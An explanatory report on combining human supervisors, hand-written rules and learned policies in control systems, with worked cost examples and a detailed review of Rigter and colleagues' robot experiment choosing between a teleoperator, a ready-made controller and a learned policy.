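# Combining human supervision, hand-designed rules and learned policies in control systems

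## The three kinds of supervision and the argument for combining them

A control system repeatedly measures the condition of a machine or process and, after each measurement, sets something such as a valve, a steering angle or the speed of a fan. For most of the history of engineering, the setting came from either a person or a rule an engineer wrote. It can now also come from a policy that a computer fits to data or finds by trial and error.

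People, rules and learned policies go wrong in different ways. A person brings expertise and can cope with surprises, but is slow and expensive. Written rules are cheap and predictable, but they usually sacrifice some performance because the engineer had to allow for bad cases. A learned policy can come close to the best achievable performance in conditions like those it was trained in, but can fail badly elsewhere. Combining all three in one machine could let each make up for the others' weaknesses, but whether this works depends heavily on the mechanism that decides which of them is in charge.

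### States, actions and policies

In a home heating system, the state is everything that affects what happens next, including the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the hour, whether the boiler is already running and whether anyone is at home. An action is a boiler setting. A policy assigns an action to every state. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023) write a policy as a function π: S → A, from the set of states S to the set of actions A. An ordinary thermostat follows a policy. It switches the boiler on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and leaves it as it is in between.

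Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy by trial and error. After each action the learner receives a number, the reward. For the house this might be the fuel bill with a minus sign, less a penalty for every degree by which the rooms are too cold. Heat that goes in at six is still there at eight, so it would be a mistake to chase the next reward alone. The learner instead adjusts its policy to raise the expected return,

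G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

which adds up the rewards to the end of the episode (here, say, a day). The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. After a winter or two, such a learner may arrive at a policy that exploits the three hours for which this particular house holds its warmth, and switches the boiler off at eight in the evening. Nobody had to write that down.

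Then a window breaks in January, and the house loses heat at a rate that never occurred in training. This state is out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations the policy was trained on. Training put no constraint on what the policy does in such a state, so it may keep the house warm enough or it may let the pipes freeze.

### Who can be in charge

In this report, a supervisor is whichever of the three (a human, a hand-designed rule or a learned policy) can set or override the action at a given moment. The term also covers anyone or anything that supplies the signal a policy learns from.

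A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions, now usually a neural network, that a computer has fitted to data or found by trial and error. Hand-designed rules are controllers or limits that engineers write from a model of the system or from experience, such as a thermostat, or a frost guard that fires the boiler below five degrees regardless of other components' commands. Human supervision means that a person corrects, approves, demonstrates or takes over the machine's actions, as when a resident turns the dial. An intervention is a takeover or correction by one supervisor while another is in charge. The fallback is the action or controller that the machine uses when the preferred one looks unsafe or is unavailable.

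The selector decides which supervisor acts, and its name varies by field. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (2021) calls it a triage policy, which determines whether the model or the human decides, and when. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) calls it an orchestrator. *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026) lists several designs from robotics. SafeDAgger hands control to an expert when it predicts that the learned policy's action would differ too much from the expert's. Recovery RL switches to a recovery behaviour based on a learned estimate of danger. LazyDAgger uses different conditions for entering and leaving expert control, which reduces switching back and forth, much as separate thresholds of 19 and 21 degrees do in a thermostat.

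Machines can also supervise people. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the example of Positive Train Control, a railway system whose rules stop the driver from going through curves or terminal areas at high speed. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) leave the task to the operator and safety to the software, an arrangement they compare with fly-by-wire aircraft.

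Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied people in charge of automated systems such as autopilots and industrial robots, gave the classic account of the human supervisor's job, which he called human supervisory control. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes its five stages: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The supervisor plans by getting to know the process and the machine and choosing goals, constraints and a strategy, then teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions. While the machine runs, the supervisor monitors it and intervenes when the instructions need revision or the situation calls for more direct control. Afterwards, the supervisor learns by reviewing what happened to inform the next plan. A short loop runs from intervening back to teaching, as when the resident wakes to a cold bedroom and moves the timer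 forward. A longer loop runs from intervening through learning to planning, as when the resident decides in April that the house needs a completely different schedule.

In Sheridan's scheme, most of the human effort falls outside the moment of takeover. This effort is the time or attention people spend demonstrating tasks to the machine and watching, correcting or recovering it. A resident who adjusts the dial only twice a year still spends some on the other stages. Park and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers supervising AI coding agents and identified seven stages, including waiting and reviewing, rather than Sheridan's five. Greater machine autonomy had redistributed the supervisory work but not eliminated it.

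In general terms, and with plenty of exceptions among particular machines, the three compare as follows.

| | Learned policy | Hand-designed rules | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per decision | Very low, after costly training | Very low, after costly engineering | High, and due again for every decision |
| Speed | Fractions of a second | Fractions of a second, often faster | A second or so at best, longer if the person was not following events |
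| Performance in routine states | Can be near-optimal | Adequate and conservative | Good, with lapses |
| Behaviour out of distribution | Hard to predict: it may hold or collapse | Predictable, though possibly the wrong thing to do | Often the best available, given time and information |
| What engineers can verify in advance | Little beyond test results | A great deal, as far as their model of the system is right | Very little; training and licensing stand in for proof |

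Human oversight of a learning system can take a very long time. Evans estimates in *Safe RL + Human Intervention* that overseeing a learner through a single Atari game would take about 100 million data points, or three years of human time at roughly one judgement a second, day and night. Slowing the machine to a human pace is a poor solution because speed and low cost are a large part of the reason for using machine learning at all, as *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (2018) points out.

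Rules take little effort per decision but a lot to write. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (Smart and Kaelbling, 2002) describes hand-coding a robot's mapping from sensors to motors as slow, tedious to debug and prone to the programmer's misconceptions. Proofs about rules are also conditional. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) notes that software limits can work without human oversight only if someone has formalised all the relevant systems and the scenarios in which the limits must apply. Engineers do this routinely for things like fuel-injector pumps, which run too fast for anyone to oversee, but nobody has done it for a city street. Any proof about a fallback covers only its recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe, given its model of the system.

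### Supervision during training and in operation

A supervisor can act on a machine during training or in operation. During training, it shapes the policy by demonstrating, scoring or blocking dangerous attempts. In operation, it changes what the machine does now. One action can do both. When the resident turns the dial down, that is an intervention, and it also becomes training data if the system logs it and learns from it. Supervision in operation requires resources for as long as the machine runs, whereas supervision during training requires them only until training ends.

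Manheim and Homewood divide the subject differently. They use "control" for what people do before or during operation to prevent failures, and "oversight" for work done afterwards or at the level of governance to detect and repair them. They add that overseers need some control to prevent a failure. In their terms, choosing between a person, a rule and a learned policy from moment to moment is control.

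An early experiment had one supervisor doing both jobs. Rosenstein and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, gave a robot arm the task of moving from one posture to another with as little effort as possible. The supervisor was a hand-made controller that drives the joints along a straight line to the goal. It always gets there, and it wastes effort. At each step the arm carried out a blend,

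a = k a_E + (1 − k) a_S

where a_S is the supervisor's action, a_E is the learner's exploratory action and k, between 0 and 1, is the learner's degree of autonomy. The same k also divided the learning. With weight k, the learner moved towards actions that had turned out better than expected and away from those that had turned out worse; with weight 1 − k, it moved towards imitating the supervisor.

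The selector, a count of visits to each state, determined how much control the learner had. The learner's autonomy began at zero and rose, up to full control, in states that the arm passed through often. In rarely visited states it gradually fell again, leaving the supervisor in charge.

In simulation, the hand-made controller alone used 258 newton-metre-seconds of effort. After 5,000 trials of learning, two example runs used 229 and 228, and the best solution Rosenstein and Barto observed used 216. Reinforcement learning alone had practically no chance of solving the task. On a real arm with seven joints, 120 trials cut effort by about 20%, while the average movement time rose from 4.16 to 4.34 seconds.

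The combination outperformed both of its parts. But for the first 10 to 20 trials on the real arm, it did worse than the controller alone, because the untrained learner's commands were close to zero and diluted the supervisor's. The arm also had the same start and goal every time, so the familiar states were those near the usual path. This made selection easier than it would be after a change such as a broken window.

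Later designs differ in whether they keep the rules after training. *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision* (2019) uses a weighted average of the same kind and shifts the weight towards the learned policy during training. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) keeps the hand-designed controller after training. This controller guides exploration early on, loses influence as the learned policy improves, and regains it in operation wherever the policy's uncertainty is high. If the weight only ever moves towards the learned policy, the rules will no longer have any influence when an unfamiliar situation arises.

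### The argument and its premises

Put as generally as possible, the case for combining runs like this.

1. Each supervisor has a characteristic weakness: the person is slow and expensive, the rules are conservative, the learned policy is unreliable out of distribution.
2. These weaknesses fall in different states, so that in nearly every state at least one supervisor does well.
3. A selector can tell those states apart, early enough to act on the difference.
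4. Building and running the combination costs less than it gains.

If all of these conditions hold, the combination performs better than the best of its parts, but if any of them fails, it may perform worse than a single system, even though the designer has to build three systems and a way to switch between them.

The argument seems to have no single origin and draws on several literatures that developed separately. One adds rules to learning. In 1993, Singh, Barto and colleagues used domain knowledge to define the actions available to a learner, so that its exploration avoided policies that lead to failure. Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, also included people. They illustrated one learning method with two supervisors, an easily designed but sub-optimal controller and a human operator who intermittently controlled a simulated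 arm. Another literature pairs people with learned policies. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) aims to use the strengths of humans and agents while mitigating the weaknesses of each, which is the same argument applied to two kinds of supervision instead of three.

*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* comes closest to arguing for combining all three kinds of supervision. It says that people are slow, that the safety of machine learning is poorly understood, and that provable limits exist only where the system's dynamics are fully known. Rigter and colleagues let one robot choose between a human operator, ready-made controllers and a learned controller. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, list humans, weaker but reliable AI systems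 and rule-based programs as possible supervisors of an autonomous system, but do not argue that they complement each other.

The weakest premise, at least in theory, is that the three kinds of supervision are weak in different states. Learned policies are weak in novel states, but so are written rules, because their author had to imagine the situation beforehand. Manheim and Homewood go further, arguing that designing such limits becomes impossible once the context changes or the scope of action is unbounded. Human supervision depends less on the kind of state than on time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that highly autonomous systems tend to run faster than people can react. People also lose attention when they watch a reliable machine for long periods. All three supervisors are therefore at their weakest in a novel situation that unfolds in half a second, and a selector can't help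 because it has no good option to choose.

The argument therefore works only if unfamiliar situations develop slowly enough for a person to respond, or if a fallback can give the person more time. Rules that handle such a situation quite badly may still be good enough to stop the machine, or hold it still, until a person has looked at it.

### How far learned policies fall

In measurements from 2026, the effect of out-of-distribution conditions on learned policies ranged from a collapse to no visible harm, sometimes for the same policy.

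*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) changed the physics of a simulated robot whose policy works from camera images. The policy scored 934.9 when friction was cut sharply and 975.5 when damping was doubled, but only 62.5 when the gearing was changed. It held up under low friction, even though that may well sound more alarming to a person than a change in gearing. Neither the size nor the description of a change shows whether the policy will cope with it, so a designer who had tested only friction and damping would have been falsely reassured.

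Handing over control can itself produce unfamiliar states. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. In each test, the original policy started a task, and then a policy retrained by an existing method to refuse that task took over. Some of the retrained policies never turned on a forbidden stove when they had control from the beginning, but turned it on every time when they took over halfway through. Across the tasks, the original policy finished the forbidden job in 99.7% of the takeover tests, and policies from six existing methods finished it in between 11.6% and 50.6%. Some left the task unfinished by dropping the bottle they were holding, which counts as success only on a narrow definition.

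To remedy this, Liu and colleagues trained on the missing states, pairing every moment of the forbidden task, including the middle, with the command to stay still and keep the gripper as it was. Completion after takeover fell to 1.3%, with no recorded drops, and in the two groups of tasks with detailed figures the robot still succeeded at 96.9% and 93.1% of its permitted tasks. They had first checked that holding still was a suitable response for each task, so the result is little evidence about tasks where it isn't, such as driving on a motorway. The experiment also complicates the argument for combining supervisors, because a selector that switches partway through a task puts the incoming supervisor into states produced by another supervisor's actions, where it may never have trained.

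Rules look better than learned policies, at least in one setting outside robotics. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) tested controllers that decide how many copies of an online service to run. The learned controllers were trained on a single randomly varying workload and then tested on five others. One standard algorithm, PPO, was economical on steady traffic, but its violations of the service target rose to 13.7 on bursty traffic and 19.1 on sudden floods. Another, SAC, rose from 1.9 on its training workload to only 8.1 on bursty traffic, but it did so by keeping more copies running all the time. A well-tuned rule that looked only at current processor use had no such loss. The paper attributes this to the rule having no training distribution to overfit. That explanation slightly overstates the rule's advantage, because someone had to calibrate it and it stays robust only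 while processor use remains the right thing to measure.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recall, disclosed by a US regulator in December 2025, over a software fault that could lead Waymo's driverless cars to pass stopped school buses. An operator can learn almost nothing about such rare states from average performance, and the paper argues that these states can dominate the total cost to society.

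### Whether a selector can tell the states apart

The policy that collapsed under the gearing change had a selector. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* added two specialist policies for a heavier robot, and the selector either called one of them or kept the ordinary policy in charge if the situation looked normal. Under low friction and doubled damping, where the ordinary policy was fine, the selector kept it in charge about 99% of the time. Under the gearing change, the selector classified the situation as normal 45.7% of the time and otherwise called a specialist that didn't help. The score was 62.2 with the selector and 62.5 without it. Two premises failed at once, since the selector could not identify the state and none of the available supervisors performed well in it.

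*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, for a learned policy that runs a local power network. When the policy's uncertainty is high, a slower but more dependable controller takes over and solves an explicit optimisation problem. At one uncertainty threshold, this fallback ran in 61.5% of unfamiliar cases and removed 88.0% of the excess constraint cost, the cost of breaking the network's operating limits. Handing over the same share of cases at random would have removed about 61.5%, so the uncertainty signal is informative. But it still triggers the fallback in many cases that don't need it. The extra calls hardly matter when the fallback is a program, but they would matter to a human supervisor, who would be alerted in about six of every ten unfamiliar cases.

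A selector fitted to data is itself a learned policy with its own training distribution, so it too can fail on unfamiliar cases. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) tested selectors that choose how software agents with a shared memory coordinate. On familiar cases, learned selectors made a safe and nearly optimal choice 95.0% to 96.7% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a fixed, readable rule. On unfamiliar cases, the simpler learned selectors fell to between 84.4% and 94.2%, while a large language-based one scored 96.1%. The language-based selector took an estimated 34 milliseconds of computing per choice, which is fine for software agents but too slow for some machines. The system also ran a fixed safety check regardless of which selector was in use. That separate check seems sensible, because a selector offers little protection if it fails in the same cases as the policy it is meant to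 guard against.

### What the combination is worth

An invented example illustrates how good the selector has to be. In it, 90% of episodes are routine, 8% are marginal and 2% are novel, and each failure carries a penalty of 100. The learned policy almost never fails in routine episodes but fails half the time in novel ones. The rules incur a penalty of about 1 in every episode because they are cautious, and they fail in one novel episode out of five. Using the person incurs a penalty of 6 in every episode, mostly for their time.

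| Cost per episode | Routine (90%) | Marginal (8%) | Novel (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 0.1 | 2 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Rules alone | 1.1 | 1.1 | 21 | 1.50 |
| Person alone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 |
| All three, perfect selector | 0.1 | 1.1 | 6 | 0.30 |
| All three, faulty selector | 0.69 | 1.1 | 28 | 1.27 |

The perfect selector assigns routine episodes to the learned policy, marginal ones to the rules and novel ones to the person, which cuts the average cost by three quarters. The faulty selector leaves half of the novel episodes with the learned policy and sends a tenth of the routine ones to the person. These errors are enough to make the average cost slightly higher than with the learned policy alone.

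The two kinds of error are far from equal. If m is the share of novel episodes that the selector misses and f is the share of routine episodes that it wrongly hands to the person, the average cost is

0.298 + 0.88 m + 5.31 f

A percentage point of false alarms raises the average cost six times as much as a percentage point of misses, because routine episodes are so common. With no misses, false alarms in 18% of routine episodes are enough to bring the cost back to 1.25. Misses alone cannot raise it that far. Even a selector that misses every novel episode leaves the average at 1.18, since the rules still help in the marginal ones. People who work on safety usually worry more about misses than false alarms. They may still be right to do so where a failure costs 100,000 instead of 100, or where novel episodes are more common than anyone supposed, and nobody knows their share in advance.

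With a perfect selector, the rules hardly matter. Removing them and leaving the marginal episodes to the learned policy raises the average only from 0.30 to 0.37. Although mediocre, the rules are an inexpensive way to handle false alarms, so they help more when the selector is faulty. Sending the faulty selector's false alarms to the rules instead of to the person lowers the average from 1.27 to 0.83.

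All of these figures leave out the cost of having the arrangement in place. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) presents a formal model that penalises the person's effort, each change of control and a high rate of switching, which is more realistic than ignoring the cost of handovers. The example also counts the cost of the person only when the selector calls on them. That might be reasonable for a surgeon on call for a hundred hospitals, but a safety driver in a test car has to be paid for every hour, including the quiet ones. If keeping someone ready adds a cost of just 1 per episode, even the perfect selector comes out at 1.30, which is worse than the learned policy with nobody watching.

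## A robot that chooses between a teleoperator, a ready-made controller and a learned policy

In an experiment first published in 2020, Rigter and colleagues gave a robot three controllers and a selector that picked one before each attempt at a task. The controllers were a person with a gamepad, a ready-made controller that could already complete most attempts, and a learned policy that started with no skill and improved during the experiment. The aim was to minimize total human effort.

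That cost was c_d for each demonstration, in which the person did the task by remote control, plus c_f for each failure, because somebody then had to free a stuck robot or pick up what it had dropped. In most of the experiments, c_d was 1 and c_f was 5. Every attempt, or episode, ended in success or failure, and the controller chosen at the start kept control until the end, so nobody could take over partway through.

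### How the selector works

The selector treats the choice as a contextual bandit, a type of problem named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that are mostly untried. In the contextual version, the gambler also sees some information before each play, and the best machine may depend on it. Here the machines are the three controllers, and the information is the episode's starting state, such as where a block lies on a table.

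For each controller, the selector uses earlier episodes to estimate the probability of success from that starting state, along with a standard deviation for the estimate. An outcome counts almost fully towards states very similar to those the robot passed through and hardly at all towards distant ones. Its weight is exp(−d²/l), where d is the distance between two states and l sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The standard deviation shrinks as relevant outcomes accumulate. Rigter and colleagues fixed the person's probability of success at 1, with no uncertainty, rather than estimating it.

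The selector then computes a cost for each controller and picks the lowest:

cost = (1 − estimated success − α × standard deviation) × c_f, plus c_d if the controller is the human

The α term lowers a controller's estimated cost when there is little data on it. Before any outcomes are recorded, the ready-made controller and the learned policy both have an estimated success of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.35. With α = 1, each has a cost of (1 − 0.8 − 0.35) × 5 = −0.75. The human's cost is 1, so the selector tries a machine first. The selector only compares costs, so it doesn't matter that a negative cost is meaningless as a forecast. If experience later brings the estimate for some starting state to 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the machine's cost becomes (1 − 0.6 − 0.1) × 5 = 1.5, and the selector calls the human.

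Rearranging the formula gives a simpler test. A machine gets the episode if

estimated success + α × standard deviation ≥ 1 − c_d / c_f

and the right-hand side is 0.8 when the costs are 1 and 5. The initial estimate sits exactly on this line, so without the allowance for uncertainty the human and the machines would start level.

The initial estimate also carries less than a third of the weight of a single observed outcome. One failure in exactly the same state, even if counted only once, lowers the estimate to about 0.19 and the standard deviation to about 0.26. Together they are well below 0.8, so the next episode from that state goes to the human or the other machine.

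This could permanently shut the learned policy out of a state, even after it had improved enough to cope there. To prevent that, the selector evaluates the learned policy using only the last 50 episodes. After a run of human demonstrations, few of the policy's own outcomes remain in this window, so the standard deviation grows again and the selector tries the policy again.

The selector is probably more certain of its estimates than it should be. The method assigns the final outcome of an episode to every state along the way, up to 50 of them, and treats these as separate trials, but fifty neighbouring states in one failed episode are much closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

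The learned policy trains on the experience of all three controllers. It learns partly by ordinary reinforcement learning and partly by imitating the actions in successful episodes run by the human or the ready-made controller. A filter switches off the imitation wherever the policy's own estimates show that its action is clearly better than the demonstrated one.

### Results in simulation

In the first task, a simulated robot arm had to push a block across a small table and over a line without letting it fall off the edge. In the second, a simulated robot 62 centimetres wide had to drive through a gap that averaged 83 centimetres and was never narrower than 68. For both tasks, Rigter and colleagues recorded one human demonstration for every possible starting state and replayed the matching one whenever the selector chose the human.

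The table gives the average total cost over 15 runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The first row is simple arithmetic, since each episode handled by a person who never fails has a cost of exactly 1.

| Method | Block pushing: cost | Human episodes (of 1,200) | Navigation: cost | Human episodes (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 | 400 |
| Ready-made controller only | 1,613 (18) | 0 | 443 (14) | 0 |
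| Learned policy only | 4,947 (39) | 0 | 1,811 (46) | 0 |
| Human and learned policy, α = 0.5 | 790 (117) | 376 | 358 (51) | 144 |
| Human and learned policy, α = 1 | 820 (119) | 332 | 366 (48) | 110 |
| Human and learned policy, α = 2 | 758 (167) | 220 | 438 (53) | 67 |
| All three, α = 1 | 746 (75) | 197 | 433 (72) | 57 |
| Demonstrations first, then learned policy (best setting) | 934 (94) | 400 | 349 (71) | 130 |
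| All three, chosen by average cost (best setting) | 1,178 (94) | 364 | 473 (56) | 153 |

In block pushing, the combination clearly beat each of its parts. The learned policy on its own failed in more than 80% of episodes, because without demonstrations it rarely learned the task in the time available. The ready-made controller failed in about 27% of episodes, but the selector mostly used it from starting states where it was likely to succeed.

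It is less clear how much the third controller, the ready-made one, helped. At α = 1, adding it lowered the total cost from 820 to 746 and the number of human demonstrations from 332 to 197. The cost counts each demonstration as 1 and each failure as 5, which implies that the robot needed 135 fewer demonstrations but failed about 12 more times (110 instead of 98).

Given the spread between runs, the difference of 74 is about twice its standard error, so it is only suggestive. The human and the learned policy also reached 758 without a third controller when α was 2, and the remaining difference of 12 is well within the noise. Rigter and colleagues ran the three-way version only at α = 1, so it might have done better at a different value.

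In navigation, the third controller raised the cost from 366 to 433. The difference is about three standard errors, so the evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit in block pushing. Human episodes fell by about half, from 110 to 57, but failures rose from about 51 to 75. Each failure adds 5 to the cost, so the extra failures added more than twice as much as the drop in human episodes removed.

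Combining all three even cost more than having the human do everything, at 433 against 400. This comparison is a little unfair to any system that learns, because most of its failures come early and 400 episodes leave little time to make up for them. The order might well reverse over several thousand episodes, but for only 400 doorways, full teleoperation would have been the better choice.

In navigation, the method with the lowest total cost, 349, used a fixed schedule instead of a selector. The human gave 130 demonstrations in a row, and then the learned policy took over permanently. Rigter and colleagues attribute this result to the task being simple enough to learn from demonstrations alone. However, the schedule's cost depends heavily on the number of demonstrations. It was 409 with 100 demonstrations and 517 with 70. In block pushing, schedules with 200 to 400 demonstrations all had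 a higher cost than every version of the selector.

### What the selector contributed

The method in the last row of the table had the same three controllers but ignored the starting state when choosing between them. It chose at random, increasingly favouring whichever controller had the lowest average cost so far. In block pushing, its cost was 1,178 at best, only slightly below that of the human alone, while the selector that used the state had a cost of 746. Part of this gap arose because the method at first chose all three controllers equally often. Even so, having three controllers helps little if the selector uses only their average performance.

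The selector also used the human more when the cost of failure was higher. Rigter and colleagues repeated the block-pushing test with only the human and the learned policy, at failure costs of 3, 5 and 7. The success level that a machine has to reach rises with these costs, from 0.67 to 0.80 and then 0.86. The human's share grew from 281 episodes to 332 and then 421. At all three failure costs, the selector had a lower overall cost than a fixed schedule with a similar number of demonstrations.

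Another test, in block pushing, examined which demonstrations the selector chose. The selector and the fixed schedule each had a limit of 120 demonstrations. The fixed schedule led at first because it received all of them at once, but the policy trained under the selector reached a high success rate sooner. Its demonstrations came from starting states it could not yet handle reliably, while the fixed schedule used some of its demonstrations on easy starting states. These results are averages over only five runs.

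### Learning from dissimilar teachers

Rigter and colleagues think the ready-made controller did harm in navigation because it steered differently from the other teacher, a person with a gamepad. It was a standard navigation program, carefully tuned for that robot. In block pushing, the ready-made controller had learned from human demonstrations, so the two teachers behaved alike.

This is plausible because the imitation part of the training penalises the squared difference between the learner's action and the teacher's. If one teacher turns 20 degrees to the left and another turns 10 degrees to the right in the same state, the action with the smallest total penalty is the average, 5 degrees to the left, which neither teacher would have chosen. A robot that averages two good approaches to a narrow gap may well hit the wall. The filter offers some protection, but only once the learner correctly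 rates its own action as better.

But the experiment does not isolate this effect, and the table suggests a simpler explanation. Adding the ready-made controller also halved the number of human demonstrations. In navigation with only the human and the learned policy, costs were higher when there were fewer demonstrations, under both the selector and the fixed schedule. With α = 2 and no ready-made controller, the selector used 67 human demonstrations and the cost was 438. With the ready-made controller, it used 57 and the cost was 433. Fewer human demonstrations could therefore explain the whole increase, even if the ready-made controller's episodes did no damage.

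They can't have helped much either. The ready-made controller ran 118 episodes on average, and its successful episodes were added to the same demonstration data as the human's. Letting the controller operate the robot while keeping its episodes out of the imitation data would distinguish between the two explanations, but Rigter and colleagues did not try this.

The right design change depends on the cause. If the cause is dissimilar teaching, engineers can keep the ready-made controller and stop the learner from copying it. If it is the shortage of human demonstrations, the problem is that the selector started saving human time too early, when that time was most useful.

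### The real robot and the limits of the test

The test on a real robot used a small wheeled machine that had to get through a partly closed door, set to one of eight positions. The selector and a fixed schedule each had one run of 400 episodes and used 142 demonstrations. The selector's total cost was 442, with 60 failures, and the fixed schedule's was 517, with 75. With only one run each, the difference could be luck, although its direction agrees with the block-pushing results. Again, a person who drove every episode without failing would have cost 400. This test also had no ready-made controller, so this framework's three-way choice has been tested only in simulation.

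There is even less evidence about hand-designed rules. In block pushing, the ready-made controller was a learned policy that Rigter and colleagues had stopped training once it could do about 70% of the tasks, so that experiment combined a person with two learned policies, one of them frozen. Only the simulated navigation task included a controller engineers had written, and that is the task in which the third option raised the cost.

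The results also depend on an idealized teleoperator. The recorded operator never failed or got tired, and the experiments applied no penalty for waiting time. The framework could estimate a fallible person's success the same way it does for the machines, but the experiments did not include such a person.

Rigter's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), reprints the experiment and adds two criticisms. First, assigning every demonstration the same penalty is unrealistic. Interrupting people every few minutes may annoy them more than asking for many demonstrations in one sitting, and a request is a greater burden on someone who is busy. Second, the selector is myopic, which Rigter calls the main limitation. It picks the controller with the lowest penalty for the current episode and ignores that a demonstration now prevents failures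 later.

### Planning ahead for the value of teaching

Myopia did limited damage in these experiments because a failure always cost several times as much as a demonstration. The selector often called the human to avoid a failure, and the resulting demonstrations also trained the learned policy. If a demonstration costs more than a failure, the right-hand side of the test above, 1 − c_d / c_f, becomes negative, so every machine passes, however bad it is, and the selector never calls the human.

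This happened when Vats, Kroemer and Likhachev (2022) tested a myopic rule modelled on Rigter's in *Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams*. Their robot arm had to press parts made of Lego bricks onto a base plate. Each attempt by the robot carried a penalty of 10, and a failure added 100. The penalty was 100 if a person did the task and 200 if a person taught the robot to do it. For a robot without the skill, trying and failing added up to 110, less than the 200 for teaching, so the robot never requested a lesson under the myopic rule.

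The paper's own planner plans over the whole list of tasks in advance. Teaching the robot a skill costs 100 more than having the person do the task, but saves 90 on each later task that the robot can then do alone. Teaching is therefore worthwhile only if the skill will work for at least two later tasks on the list. The planner predicts this with a neural network that compares two tasks and estimates whether a skill learned on one will work on the other. In ten sets of ten Lego tasks, this planner had the lowest total cost of the methods tested.

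Rigter objects that a predictor of this kind needs many demonstrations, which seems to defeat the purpose of saving human effort. Vats and colleagues largely avoided this need by training the predictor in a crude simulation. The simulation ignored the physics of the bricks and checked only whether the robot's taps would cover the whole part, so someone still had to know that coverage was what mattered.

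The Lego experiment also used hand-designed rules. Engineers wrote the movements for picking up a part and wiggling it into place, and the robot learned only the final tapping. The hand-designed and learned movements ran in a fixed order, so no selector chose between them.

A later planner also decides when to ask about a person's preferences, such as which bin an object belongs in. In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat a lesson like a new warehouse, which costs a lot to open but makes every later delivery in the area cheap. They tested the planner on a real conveyor belt with 20 objects per run, with a penalty of 50 for each object the person handled and 100 for each lesson. The average total penalty over four runs was 870, compared with 1,075 for an adapted version of the earlier planner. The total would have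 been 1,000 if the person had handled every object, so the adapted planner did worse than using no robot.

In a fifth run, the robot failed to learn how to pick up a white mug, possibly because the shiny surface interfered with its camera. The older planner kept requesting the same lesson. The new planner stopped requesting lessons on mugs after one failure and left 19 of the 20 objects to the person, at a total cost of 1,280. It stopped because it updates its estimate of whether teaching works. Rigter's selector doesn't need this estimate because it evaluates the policy only by its results. To plan ahead, the robot has to know its coming tasks, which may be possible in a factory with a day's orders but usually isn't in a household. The new planner also couldn't choose a ready-made controller.

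### Pricing an interruption

*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani et al., 2024) presents a selector that predicts the burden of asking a person for help instead of treating it as fixed. The selector is for a robot that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. The robot has six ways of picking up food and learns which one suits which food. It can also ask the user, and does so when the possible loss from picking the wrong method exceeds a scaling factor times the predicted burden of the question.

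The model that predicts this burden comes from a study in which 106 people answered a robot's questions while doing other tasks, such as adding numbers or transcribing a video. Fourteen had mobility limitations, and three were occupational therapists who simulated such limitations. The model accounts for how hard and how recent the earlier questions were, so a second question asked right after the first can add more burden than one asked later.

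In a study with 19 users, the selector had a 26% higher success rate than a robot that never asked, and raised the users' workload by 47% less than one that always did. In simulation, the results depended heavily on the estimated burden of the questions. With a burden model fitted to people without mobility limitations, the robot asked about 87% of the time and its average task reward was 0.67, compared with 0.29 for the robot that never asked. With a model fitted to people with such limitations, it asked less often and the reward dropped to 0.34. The people who most need the robot to succeed would then have had one that was bad at picking up food. The burden model measures only how tiring the questions are, so it cannot be used to tell whether they would accept more failures in exchange for fewer questions.

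### Giving each supervisor its own part of the task

*Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) describes the later experiment that comes closest to using all three kinds of supervision, though it divides the work differently. Engineers supply a planner that can move a robot arm through free space and carry objects, but can't reliably do steps that involve delicate contact, such as fitting a rod into a hole. During training, the planner runs the robot until it reaches such a step, hands control to a person, and takes it back once the step is complete. A policy then learns from the segments the person controlled and replaces the person in operation. Because the engineers decide in advance which steps the planner must hand over, the selector doesn't have to estimate each option's chance of success.

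Fifteen users each spent ten minutes per task with this system and ten minutes with ordinary remote control, which required them to demonstrate the whole task. The table gives averages per user.

| Task | Demonstrations, ordinary / with planner | Success of the trained robot, ordinary / with planner |
|---|---|---|
| Making coffee | 11.2 / 28.7 | 24.4% / 90.7% |
| Fitting a square part, wide range of starting positions | 11.1 / 49.8 | 1.2% / 80.0% |
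| Assembling three pieces, wide range of starting positions | 7.8 / 15.1 | 0% / 27.7% |

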